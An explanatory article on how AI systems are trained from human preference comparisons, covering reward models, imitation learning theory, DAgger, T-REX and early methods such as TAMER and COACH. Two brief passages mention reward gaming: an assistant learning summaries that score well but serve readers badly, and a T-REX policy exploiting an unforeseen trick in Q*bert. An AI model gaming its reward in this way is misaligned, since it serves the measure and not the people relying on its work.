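# Learning from human preferences: how AI systems are trained by asking people to judge their behaviour

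## Teaching by example and teaching by judgement

In learning from human preferences, people judge an AI system's own behaviour, usually by saying which of two attempts is better, and training then makes the preferred kind of behaviour more likely. This suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. People recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to define one as a function of the robot's sensor readings. The method has since become a standard step in building language models, the systems behind chatbots. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems.

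The simpler alternative to learning from human judgements is to train a system to copy examples of good behaviour. Developers of language models commonly train them on examples first and judgements afterwards.

Training an assistant to write summaries shows how teaching by example differs from teaching by judgement. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained one on posts from the discussion site Reddit and the short summaries that the posters had written themselves. In one post, a 20-year-old man is nervous and excited about his first ever date, which is the next day. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there. The assistant must reduce this to fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers' standard for a good summary was how faithfully it conveys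 the post to someone who can read only the summary.

### Copying good summaries

The assistant starts out as a language model that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token. Given the beach post, it assigns a probability to every possible first token, picks one, and repeats this until the summary is complete. Every possible summary therefore has some probability, though nearly all of these are tiny. A rule like this, which gives the probability of each possible action in a situation, is called a policy. For a chess program, the situation is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. For the assistant, the situation is the post plus whatever it has written so far, and the action is the next token. Training improves the summaries only by changing the policy's probabilities.

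To teach by example, people write good summaries of many posts. Each summary is a demonstration. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrations by adjusting its internal numbers so that the words people wrote become more probable. When the set of examples is fixed, robotics researchers call this behaviour cloning, and language model developers call it supervised fine-tuning.

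For the beach post, the demonstration is the poster's own summary, which includes the phrase "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone who read only that line might well think the couple had been together for three years. Imitation still treats the line as the right answer, because a method that only copies examples cannot detect their flaws.

### Judging the assistant's own attempts

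In the second way of teaching, the assistant writes two summaries and a person says which is better. Stiennon and colleagues print two machine-written summaries of the beach post that could be compared this way. In the first, the post's writer has a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. The second includes the details that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling there, and that he is a bit nervous and excited. Someone who has read the post may well choose the second, because it keeps the facts that explain why he is asking.

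The answer is a comparison, and the person who gives it is called a rater. (Research papers also use "labeler", "annotator" and, in more mathematical work, "oracle".) Raters don't need to be able to write a good summary, explain their choice or give a numerical score. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble making fine numerical distinctions consistently.

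A demonstration gives a whole answer, perhaps thirty words long, but doesn't show how any other answer would rate. A comparison gives only a choice between two options, but both come from the assistant, so the choice bears on mistakes the assistant really makes. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction between preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal behind demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning the expert supplies the behaviour, whereas in preference learning the algorithm supplies it and the expert evaluates it.

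### Turning judgements into a reward

Learning from comparisons calls for another kind of training, reinforcement learning, because a policy can't copy a judgement such as "the second one is better". Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy makes an attempt, the attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score.

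Summaries don't come with a score. Programmers can count how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote, as the standard automatic measure ROUGE does, but Stiennon and colleagues regard this as a rough proxy for quality. Training also involves too many attempts for raters to read each one and supply the reward themselves. Ziegler and colleagues collected about 60,000 human judgements for summarisation, while their training procedure ran through two million attempts. Christiano and colleagues, who worked with games and simulated robots, likewise judged it prohibitively expensive to use people directly as the source of reward.

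Developers get around this by training a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgements. In the summary example, it takes in a post and a summary and returns one number. It is trained on the raters' comparisons until it tends to give higher numbers to the summaries they chose than to the ones they rejected. A statistical assumption called the Bradley–Terry model usually links the numbers to the choices. The trained reward model can then score millions of summaries that no person has read.

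The reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited set of summaries, and a policy that drifts far enough will produce text unlike anything in that set. Developers therefore keep a copy of the assistant from before preference training, called the reference policy, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the old and new assistants give the same probability to every summary of the beach post, and it grows as the new one comes to favour summaries the old one would hardly have written.

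Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable, and to discourage the policy from settling on one kind of answer. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a given style, they asked raters only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Once round the loop

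With these parts in place, the whole procedure has four steps.

1. The assistant writes several summaries of each post in a large collection.
2. Raters read a post with two of its summaries and say which is better.
3. The developers fit the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write summaries that the reward model scores highly, less the penalty for straying from the reference policy.

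The assistant now writes differently, so the developers can sample new summaries from it and start again at the first step.

Descriptions of the procedure divide it into different numbers of steps. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists three, because it treats sampling outputs and asking people to judge them as one step. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the summary work, lists four, because it includes the initial training of the summariser. The method for following instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) also begins with demonstrations, in which people show the model what a good answer looks like before raters compare its outputs. Imitating these demonstrations makes the assistant competent enough for the comparisons to be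 useful, since a rater would have little basis for choosing between two incoherent drafts of the beach summary.

The steps can also run at the same time. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the policy kept practising while people answered questions, and the reward model learned from their answers as they arrived. The supply of human answers limits the process. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the same cycle of collecting data, modelling reward and optimising the policy, and calls data collection the critical bottleneck.

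### What makes the teaching interactive

A school that marks one exam paper and a tutor who watches a pupil work both judge the pupil's work, but the tutor can respond to what the pupil does next. Preference learning resembles the tutor in two ways.

In teaching by judgement, raters assess what the learner currently does. Early on, a rater may have to choose between a draft that invents a fact about the beach trip and one that leaves out the beach. If training goes well, such drafts become rare, and the rater later chooses between accurate summaries that differ in emphasis. People who wrote demonstrations at the outset could not have known which errors the assistant would make.

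Later questions also depend on earlier answers, even if nobody plans it, because the answers shape the reward model, which shapes the policy that writes the next summaries. Developers can also plan it. Christiano and colleagues used their reward models to find pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, and asked the raters to judge those. Finding out what people want by asking them chosen questions, usually over several rounds, is called preference elicitation. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) discuss this in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their view, the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is that a person defines the objective and refines it during training, whereas a designer would normally fix it in advance.

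The amount of interaction varies in practice. Online training gathers judgements on new behaviour from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats both as forms of the same method. Much work falls in between. Stiennon and colleagues sent their raters large batches and retrained after each. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a loop that could be repeated indefinitely, but most of its comparisons were of outputs from models trained by imitation, and only some were of outputs from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

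Running the loop only once is cheaper and much easier to organise, but the reward model must then score later summaries using what it learned from comparisons between earlier ones.

### Two names and no settled usage

Researchers call this method preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Kaufmann and colleagues, RLHF is the later term and at first meant the same as PbRL, but they increasingly see it as the broader one. On their reading, PbRL covers relative judgements, such as which of two summaries is better or how four summaries rank. RLHF also covers other kinds of feedback. For example, a rater might give the beach summary a mark, correct a wrong phrase in it, or explain in a sentence what it lacks. Kaufmann and colleagues add that researchers do not universally agree on these distinctions.

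Recent papers also use these terms differently. Like Kaufmann and colleagues, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses RLHF as the umbrella term, but it includes demonstrations under that term, while they keep demonstrations separate. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF and preference-based reinforcement learning as synonyms. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) uses RLHF to mean Christiano and colleagues' method, which it treats as one type of preference-based reinforcement learning.

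*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and presents RLHF and PbRL as competing approaches. It describes RLHF as vulnerable because of its learned reward model, and PbRL as more robust because it uses the comparisons directly. This contrast is hard to defend, since the work's own preference-based algorithm also keeps an estimate of a reward model.

The name a paper uses for its method is thus a poor guide to what its researchers did. It is more useful to check whether they learned a reward from people's judgements and then trained a policy on it, which is the core sense of RLHF and fits the four steps above. Some newer techniques for language models skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues are willing to call these RLHF too.

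### What the method depends on

Anyone deciding whether to train an assistant in this way needs answers to three questions.

One advantage of judgements over examples, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that they "can be easier to provide than demonstrations". For some tasks they are no easier, and a person who can write an excellent summary in a minute may teach the system more by writing it than by choosing between two poor ones.

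The procedure in the same paper assumes that the person giving judgements has desires consistent with some reward function, as if each rater judged summaries on a fixed scale of quality. Actual raters disagree with one another, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that theirs were relying on simple rules of thumb.

The assistant is trained against a prediction of what raters would say, so it can learn to write summaries that score well but serve the reader badly. Even a perfect prediction would be limited by what raters can judge. Anyone can check a summary of the beach post in seconds, but a rater without time to read a 400-page report can't tell which of two summaries of it is faithful.

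## When to ask for judgements instead of examples

Training on examples needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, and the people who write the examples can stop once they have written enough. A developer who also wants judgements should be able to name something the model would not learn from examples. Researchers have proposed several candidates, and some of their arguments have held up better than others.

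### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a policy learns to drive by copying a careful driver. (Research papers call the demonstrator the expert.) The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so every example shows the road from there. If the policy drifts towards the verge, it has no example of how to get back, and it may well make a worse mistake that takes it even further from the examples. The same problem can arise with text. An assistant that opens its summary of the beach post with "My girlfriend and I" has to continue from those words, even if no demonstration began that way.

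*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how badly such errors can compound. Suppose a task has H steps, and the policy has probability ε of departing from the expert's action in a situation the expert would have reached. If the policy's actions did not affect later steps, it would make about Hε mistakes. When they do, the expected loss can be of order H²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) informally derives a bound on the expected number of failed steps in a task of H steps. A policy with error rate ε makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it is completely lost from then on, it fails at H − t + 1 steps. Weighting these failures by their probability and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most H²ε steps. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001,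 the bound is 10 steps and the exact sum is about 4.9. If mistakes were independent, the expected loss would be only 0.1 steps.

The best-known remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. The developers train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
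2. The policy acts by itself, and the developers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The developers add these answers to the earlier examples, retrain the policy on everything, and return to the second step.

The policy now has examples of how to get back from the verge. In tests on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

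Its guarantee is of order μHε, where μ, the recoverability constant, is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.1μ. On a wide, empty road the expert can correct a bad turn within a step or two, so μ is about 1 and the bound is about 0.1. On a cliff road one bad turn can lose all 100 steps, so μ is 100 and the bound is 10, the same as for plain copying.

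Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that recoverability often fails in such risky settings. In their method, the expert takes control during training only when the learner's intended action would worsen the outcome by more than a set threshold. On a driving simulator and Atari games, the method came close to the expert's performance with much less of the expert's time than earlier methods.

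The argument so far supports interactive teaching, which covers the situations the learner actually reaches. It doesn't yet favour judgements over examples, because the expert in DAgger still supplies examples. Judgements of the learner's own attempts also cover these situations, and the rater need not know the right action.

### Does asking the expert really help?

Later theory weakened even the case for interaction. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learning method there is a task on which the loss is at least of order |S|H²/N, even if the learner can question the expert while it practises. Here |S| is the number of possible situations, H is the length of an episode and N is the number of episodes. Some situations never come up during those episodes, so the learner has no information about what the expert would do in them or where its own actions would lead. Plain behaviour cloning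 already achieves the same rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, so DAgger cannot improve on that rate in the worst case.

They also found that, after a single demonstration, cloning makes no mistakes on the example Ross and Bagnell had used to show that errors compound. Ross and Bagnell's result describes how badly a policy with a given error rate may perform, but not how high the error rate will be after training on a given amount of data.

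Rajaraman and colleagues' setting resembles a lookup table, in which learning what to do in one situation doesn't help in another. Neural networks do generalise between situations, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied more general learners in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They focused on the case where the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, a condition called realizability. A network meets this condition if some setting of its internal numbers would make it behave exactly like the expert, whether or not training finds that setting.

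Their result depends on how training measures error. The older analysis counted disagreements with the expert one step at a time. Foster and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Developers also use this loss in supervised fine-tuning. Added up over an episode, it measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions. Foster and colleagues proved that, with this loss and a deterministic expert, the policy's shortfall in performance grows only in proportion to H. To keep the same accuracy in a task twice as long, a developer needs about twice as many demonstrations, rather than the four times as many implied by the older bound. They also proved that no method of questioning the expert can do better in general without further assumptions.

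In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the copies did no worse relative to the expert as the task grew longer, which agreed with the theory.

The quadratic growth returns if the policy has to learn a separate, unrelated rule for every step, and it can return if the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues still think that interaction probably helps in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to show why.

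### When the learner cannot match the expert

One explanation is that real learners often cannot represent their teachers. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this on language models. They used three sets of problems:

- Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Given the numbers 8, 3, 2 and 1, for example, the model must combine them to make 24.
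- GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems.
- DeepScaleR, a training set for harder mathematics, with tests that included problems from the American competition AIME.

For each set, they improved a small model by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers, and used the improved model as the expert. They then fine-tuned the original model, the student, on the expert's written solutions. The expert was the same network with different internal numbers, so the student could certainly represent it.

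Under these conditions, plain fine-tuning matched the expert on all three sets. The researchers also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns from the probability the expert assigns to them. This interactive form of imitation, like DAgger, improved neither accuracy nor the speed of learning.

When the student could not represent the expert, however, fine-tuning fell well short of it. The researchers saw this on Countdown, where they trained the student on ready-made correct solutions, and on GSM8K, where they used solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets more than 95% of the problems right. Fine-tuning also did more harm to the student's other abilities. Its score on a test of general knowledge dropped by more than 2 points during GSM8K training, compared with at most half a point when it learned from the expert it could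 represent.

Zhang and colleagues explain the shortfall with a theorem that applies even to single-step tasks, where errors cannot compound. An expert might solve 99 problems in 100 by a method the student cannot learn, and only one by a method it can. All the solutions are correct, but 99 of them are of little use to the student. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations the student needs grows in proportion to how rare the usable ones are, so here it could need about a hundred times as many as if all of them were usable.

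Feedback on the student's own solutions avoids this difficulty, because the student can already write them, but the feedback must favour the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues separately distilled two teachers of equal size into the same small student, which scored 25.0% on AIME problems before distillation. The score rose to 32.8% with one teacher but only to 27.1% with the other. The first teacher's probabilities were better aligned with whether an answer was right.

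Similarly, raters who compare a model's attempts judge behaviour it can already produce. The finding is therefore the best current reason to expect that interaction helps a weak learner with a strong teacher, though in the experiments other models gave the feedback.

The teacher that is easiest to copy is not necessarily the best one. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared several teachers for models that work by typing computer commands. The student had the most trouble imitating DeepSeek-V3.2, with a training loss of 0.183, yet that teacher's demonstrations led to the best results on the actual tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6, each with a loss of only 0.063, led to weaker results. The paper's explanation is that a teacher that is hard to imitate may have habits the student lacks, such as systematic observation. With so few teachers,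 this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to choose demonstrations by how well the student fits them.

### Grave and trivial errors

Imitation has another weakness, even in a one-step task. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) notes that most imitation methods use only the demonstrator's "correct" action and ignore how bad the alternatives would be.

The logarithmic loss does not distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. Suppose a demonstration says that the couple will cycle to the beach, and the assistant gives the word "beach" a probability of 0.7. The loss for that word is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, whether the remaining probability lies on "seaside", which would do no harm, or on "airport", which would make the summary false. With enough data and a large enough model, the distinction stops mattering because the model copies the demonstrations almost exactly.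 But a model that has to make some errors gets no guidance from the loss about which to avoid. A rater who sees "seaside" in one summary and "airport" in the other provides that guidance by preferring the first.

For the same reason, how much a model's answers differ from an expert's is a poor measure of their quality. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model trained on its output, collecting 840 answers from each to the same AIME problems. The distributions of answer length differed by 30 percentage points, and the share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29. Accuracy differed by about 5 points, so much of the difference between the models had little to do with correctness.

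### Work that nobody can demonstrate

When nobody can produce good examples, people can be asked for judgements instead, because it is often easier to check work than to produce it. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) mention an untrained person trying to teach a robot a household chore by moving its arm. They add that even fairly skilled people find it hard to perform optimally at complex video games or high-frequency stock trading. The classic case is the simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues taught to do a backflip, since people can recognise a backflip without being able to work the robot's joints.

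This limit has become less strict for language models, because another model can provide the demonstrations. The developer of a small model can get excellent demonstrations from a larger one, as in the GSM8K experiment, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to get them from.

People who can demonstrate a task may still demonstrate the wrong thing. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that people often do not behave as they would want a machine to. A driver who regularly speeds may want an automated car to keep to the limit. The man who summed up his beach post as "First date after 3 years in a relationship" might well have preferred a clearer summary if someone had shown him one. In both cases, asking people to compare options lets them express a preference that a demonstration of their habits would miss.

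### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer the goal behind the habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine that goal.

Take someone who keeps losing at chess. Perhaps they want to win and play badly, or perhaps they want to lose and play well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and blunders. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward whatsoever, some planner would turn it into exactly the actions observed. They give three extreme examples that fit every possible person:

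- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they do take, and always does what they want.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

More demonstrations do not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue that the three extreme explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so "wants to win, plays badly" is about as simple as "wants to lose, plays well". The observer therefore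 has to add an assumption about how people's actions relate to their wants.

The theorem does not affect plain copying, because a system can reproduce its teacher's actions without knowing the goal behind them. The theorem matters when the system has to act in new circumstances or do better than its teacher, because then it needs to know the goal.

The theorem still applies to comparisons, because a rater who always picked the worse summary would give the same answers as an honest rater with the opposite taste. Training on comparisons assumes that raters mostly choose what they think is better, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for. This is easier to defend than assuming that everything people do serves their goals well, because the rater is asked directly which option is better.

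### Can a copy surpass the original?

Brown and colleagues showed that a system trained on demonstrations can do much better than its demonstrators if someone also ranks the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, fits a reward to the ranking, so that better demonstrations receive higher totals, and then trains a new policy on that reward. The ranking rules out some rewards that would fit the demonstrations alone. For instance, a reward of zero for everything fits any set of demonstrations, but it doesn't fit a ranking because it gives them all the same total.

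T-REX learned each of eight Atari games from 12 demonstrations by partly trained programs, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. Behaviour cloning, given the same demonstrations, scored below the demonstrations' average in every game.

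T-REX failed in the game Hero, scoring nothing when the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Q\*bert, the best demonstration scored 800 and T-REX scored more than 32,000, but the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The policy had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare videos of the games, their rankings agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Trained on these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

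In these results, judgements helped the systems outperform their demonstrators. One variant needed no one to rank the attempts, because the researchers recorded a program while it was learning and assumed that its later attempts were better than its earlier ones. On simulated robots this worked about as well as true rankings in most cases, but it requires a demonstrator who is visibly improving.

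A model can outperform the people it imitates without any human judgements. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and another only from games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of about 1500.

The explanation is a kind of majority vote. If each weak player blunders in different positions, most of them will play a sound move in any given position, and a model trained on all their games will give that move the highest probability. How reliably the model plays it depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable options. At the ordinary setting, the model's play is an average of its teachers' play, and the researchers proved that such an average can never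 beat the best of them. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always plays its most probable move, so the individual players' blunders disappear.

A vote cannot correct mistakes that most voters share. The researchers found that the effect depended on diversity in the data, and a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways for a copy to beat its sources. It can collect the knowledge of different specialists, provided that each writes mostly about their own subject. It can also combine knowledge that no single source had put together, if the data are varied enough. The taxonomy does not cover discovering a skill that none of the sources has.

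The limit of learning from examples therefore seems closer to what the demonstrators know collectively than to what the best of them can do. To go beyond it, a system has to try something new and use a judge or a test to find out whether it is better.

### Why developers usually use both

Examples and judgements make up for each other's weaknesses. Examples quickly make the learner's attempts worth comparing, and they matter even more for a robot, which may damage itself if it starts without them. Judgements can then correct the remaining faults and, as Kaufmann and colleagues put it, prevent overfitting to the demonstrated behaviour.

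*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) gave the first theoretical account of how much examples reduce the number of judgements needed. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first clones the expert from demonstrations, then draws a boundary around the clone wide enough to contain the expert's true policy with high probability. The boundary narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. BRIDGE then asks a person to compare pairs of attempts made by policies inside the boundary.

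The result is a bound on regret, which is the total shortfall of the policies tried during T rounds of questions compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n·γ)

where γ is the probability of the rarest thing the expert ever does at a given step. Suppose there are 100 rounds of questions. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 reduces the first term from about 15.5 to 3.1 and divides the second by ten. If the expert's behaviour includes very rare actions, γ is small and the guarantee is weaker.

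BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or preference learning alone in four simulated tasks, two with a small set of discrete choices and two with continuous movement. The benefit shrank when the demonstrations were poorer. Drawing the boundary too tightly could exclude the best policy.

The theorem by Macuglia and colleagues assumes that the expert's policy is the best one available and that the learner can represent it. With unlimited demonstrations the regret falls to zero, but by then the learner could simply copy the expert without asking questions. The theorem therefore shows that good demonstrations reduce the number of questions a learner needs. Developers often ask questions because they want the learner to do better than mediocre demonstrations, and the theorem does not show how much better questions can make it.

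For a developer deciding what to collect, the evidence points to the following choices.

| Situation | What to collect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People or a stronger model can do the task well, and the learner is capable of doing it the same way | Examples | Fine-tuning can match the expert, and interaction may add nothing |
| The learner gets into situations that the examples don't cover, and an expert knows what to do there | More examples, from those situations | This helps most where the learner can recover from its mistakes |
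| Nobody can demonstrate the task well, but people can recognise good attempts, and the learner already makes some | Judgements | Raters need only say which attempt is better |
| Good examples exist, but the learner can't match them or the developer wants to surpass them | Both, starting with examples | Examples make the first attempts worth judging, and judgements then apply to work within the learner's reach |
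| A program can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones | An automatic check, after some examples if the learner rarely succeeds | The program can check far more attempts than people can |

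## The 2017 procedure and the work that led to it

When people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, researchers need a way to train AI systems from people's judgements. Several groups worked on this before 2017, but only with small problems, such as getting a car up a hill or a robot through a maze. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published a procedure that drew on this work and worked for much harder tasks.

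### Rewarding the learner by hand

The most direct way to judge a system is to watch it act and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a method called TAMER on this idea. They wanted to let people who can't program teach an agent (a system that acts in some environment, such as a robot or a game player). They also wanted the agent to learn from few attempts, because failed attempts can be dangerous, for example if a self-driving car crashes.

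Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of many earlier actions earned a delayed reward. A human trainer can do much of this work. Someone who sees a Tetris piece leave a gap knows it will cause trouble later and can press "bad" straight away. TAMER therefore trains a model to predict the trainer's feedback on each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

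Some tasks move too fast for a person to judge each action separately. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to get out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so TAMER spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game on average. An earlier learning program had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs that practised for thousands of games did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve TAMER further.

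### What praise means

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whatever the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people don't give feedback this way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog, whose behaviour was scripted, to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a dog that walked straight across the forbidden squares, some saw one that detoured around them, and some saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

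The workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round received an average rating of 9.8 from workers who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. On average, workers rated the same step positively only when it was an improvement on what they had seen before.

MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = 1. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one's advantage drops to about 2 − 3 = −1. The best action's advantage falls to about zero, which fits how trainers stop praising something the learner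 has mastered.

COACH makes an action more probable after praise and less probable after criticism, in proportion to the strength of the feedback, whereas TAMER treats the feedback as a measurement of how good the action is. The difference showed up when MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was less than TAMER predicted, so its estimate for staying still went down. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

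COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the results don't show how well a newcomer would do. The "C" in COACH stands for "convergent". MacGlashan and colleagues argued that the method reaches a policy that no small change can improve if the feedback equals the advantage. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

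COACH learns only while someone is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues judged this infeasible for Atari games, where learning a good policy takes thousands of hours of play. TAMER's model of the trainer can still be used to choose actions after the trainer has left. In this way it resembles the later reward model, though Knox and Stone used it only to choose the next action.

### Ranking whole attempts

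A trainer who gives feedback by key press still has to rate each piece of behaviour. In swarm robotics, where many small robots work together, even that may be too hard, because the goal concerns the whole group. Nobody knows what reward one robot should get, and an expert can't demonstrate the behaviour by acting as one of the robots. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), asked the expert only to rank a robot's new attempt against its earlier ones.

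Their method groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar readings and treats each cluster as one state. It describes each attempt by the share of time spent in each cluster, and weights the clusters so that the attempts the expert preferred score higher. The robot then tries out variations of its policy on its own, shows the expert one that scores well or visits unfamiliar states, and uses the expert's answer to refine the weights.

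In a maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 attempts on average, compared with 140 for a search that asked the expert about every candidate. The learned weights reduced the number by filtering out poor candidates before the expert saw them. The "expert" was a program that preferred whichever attempt got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot was also simulated, although Akrour and colleagues were aiming at settings without a simulator.

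In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked single actions. From a given state, their method tries each action, follows the current policy to the end, and compares the outcomes. It then learns a rule that sorts the available actions from most to least promising. This lets reinforcement learning use outcomes that someone can rank but can't put a number on. No expert took part while the system learned, so the work contributed more to learning from rankings than to collecting rankings from people.

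### Shorter attempts and fewer questions

A person who ranks whole attempts has to watch them from beginning to end. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), used short excerpts instead, usually ten steps long. Both excerpts in a pair started from the same situation, and the expert chose the one closer to the desired behaviour. The method inferred from these choices which policies the expert might have in mind and how probable each was.

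It could also choose its questions. In Mountain Car, it learned as much from 50 questions chosen for how much they were expected to change these probabilities as from more than 500 random ones. In a bicycle-balancing task, choosing the questions made little difference. Here, too, a program answered in place of an expert.

In *APRIL*, published the same year, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) added active query selection to their ranking method. Many sets of weights usually fit the expert's answers so far. For each attempt it might show next, APRIL takes the higher of that attempt's value and the best earlier attempt's value under each set of weights that still fits, then averages the results. It shows the expert the attempt with the highest average. An attempt that might be very good is worth showing even if it may well be bad, because the best earlier attempt is still available.

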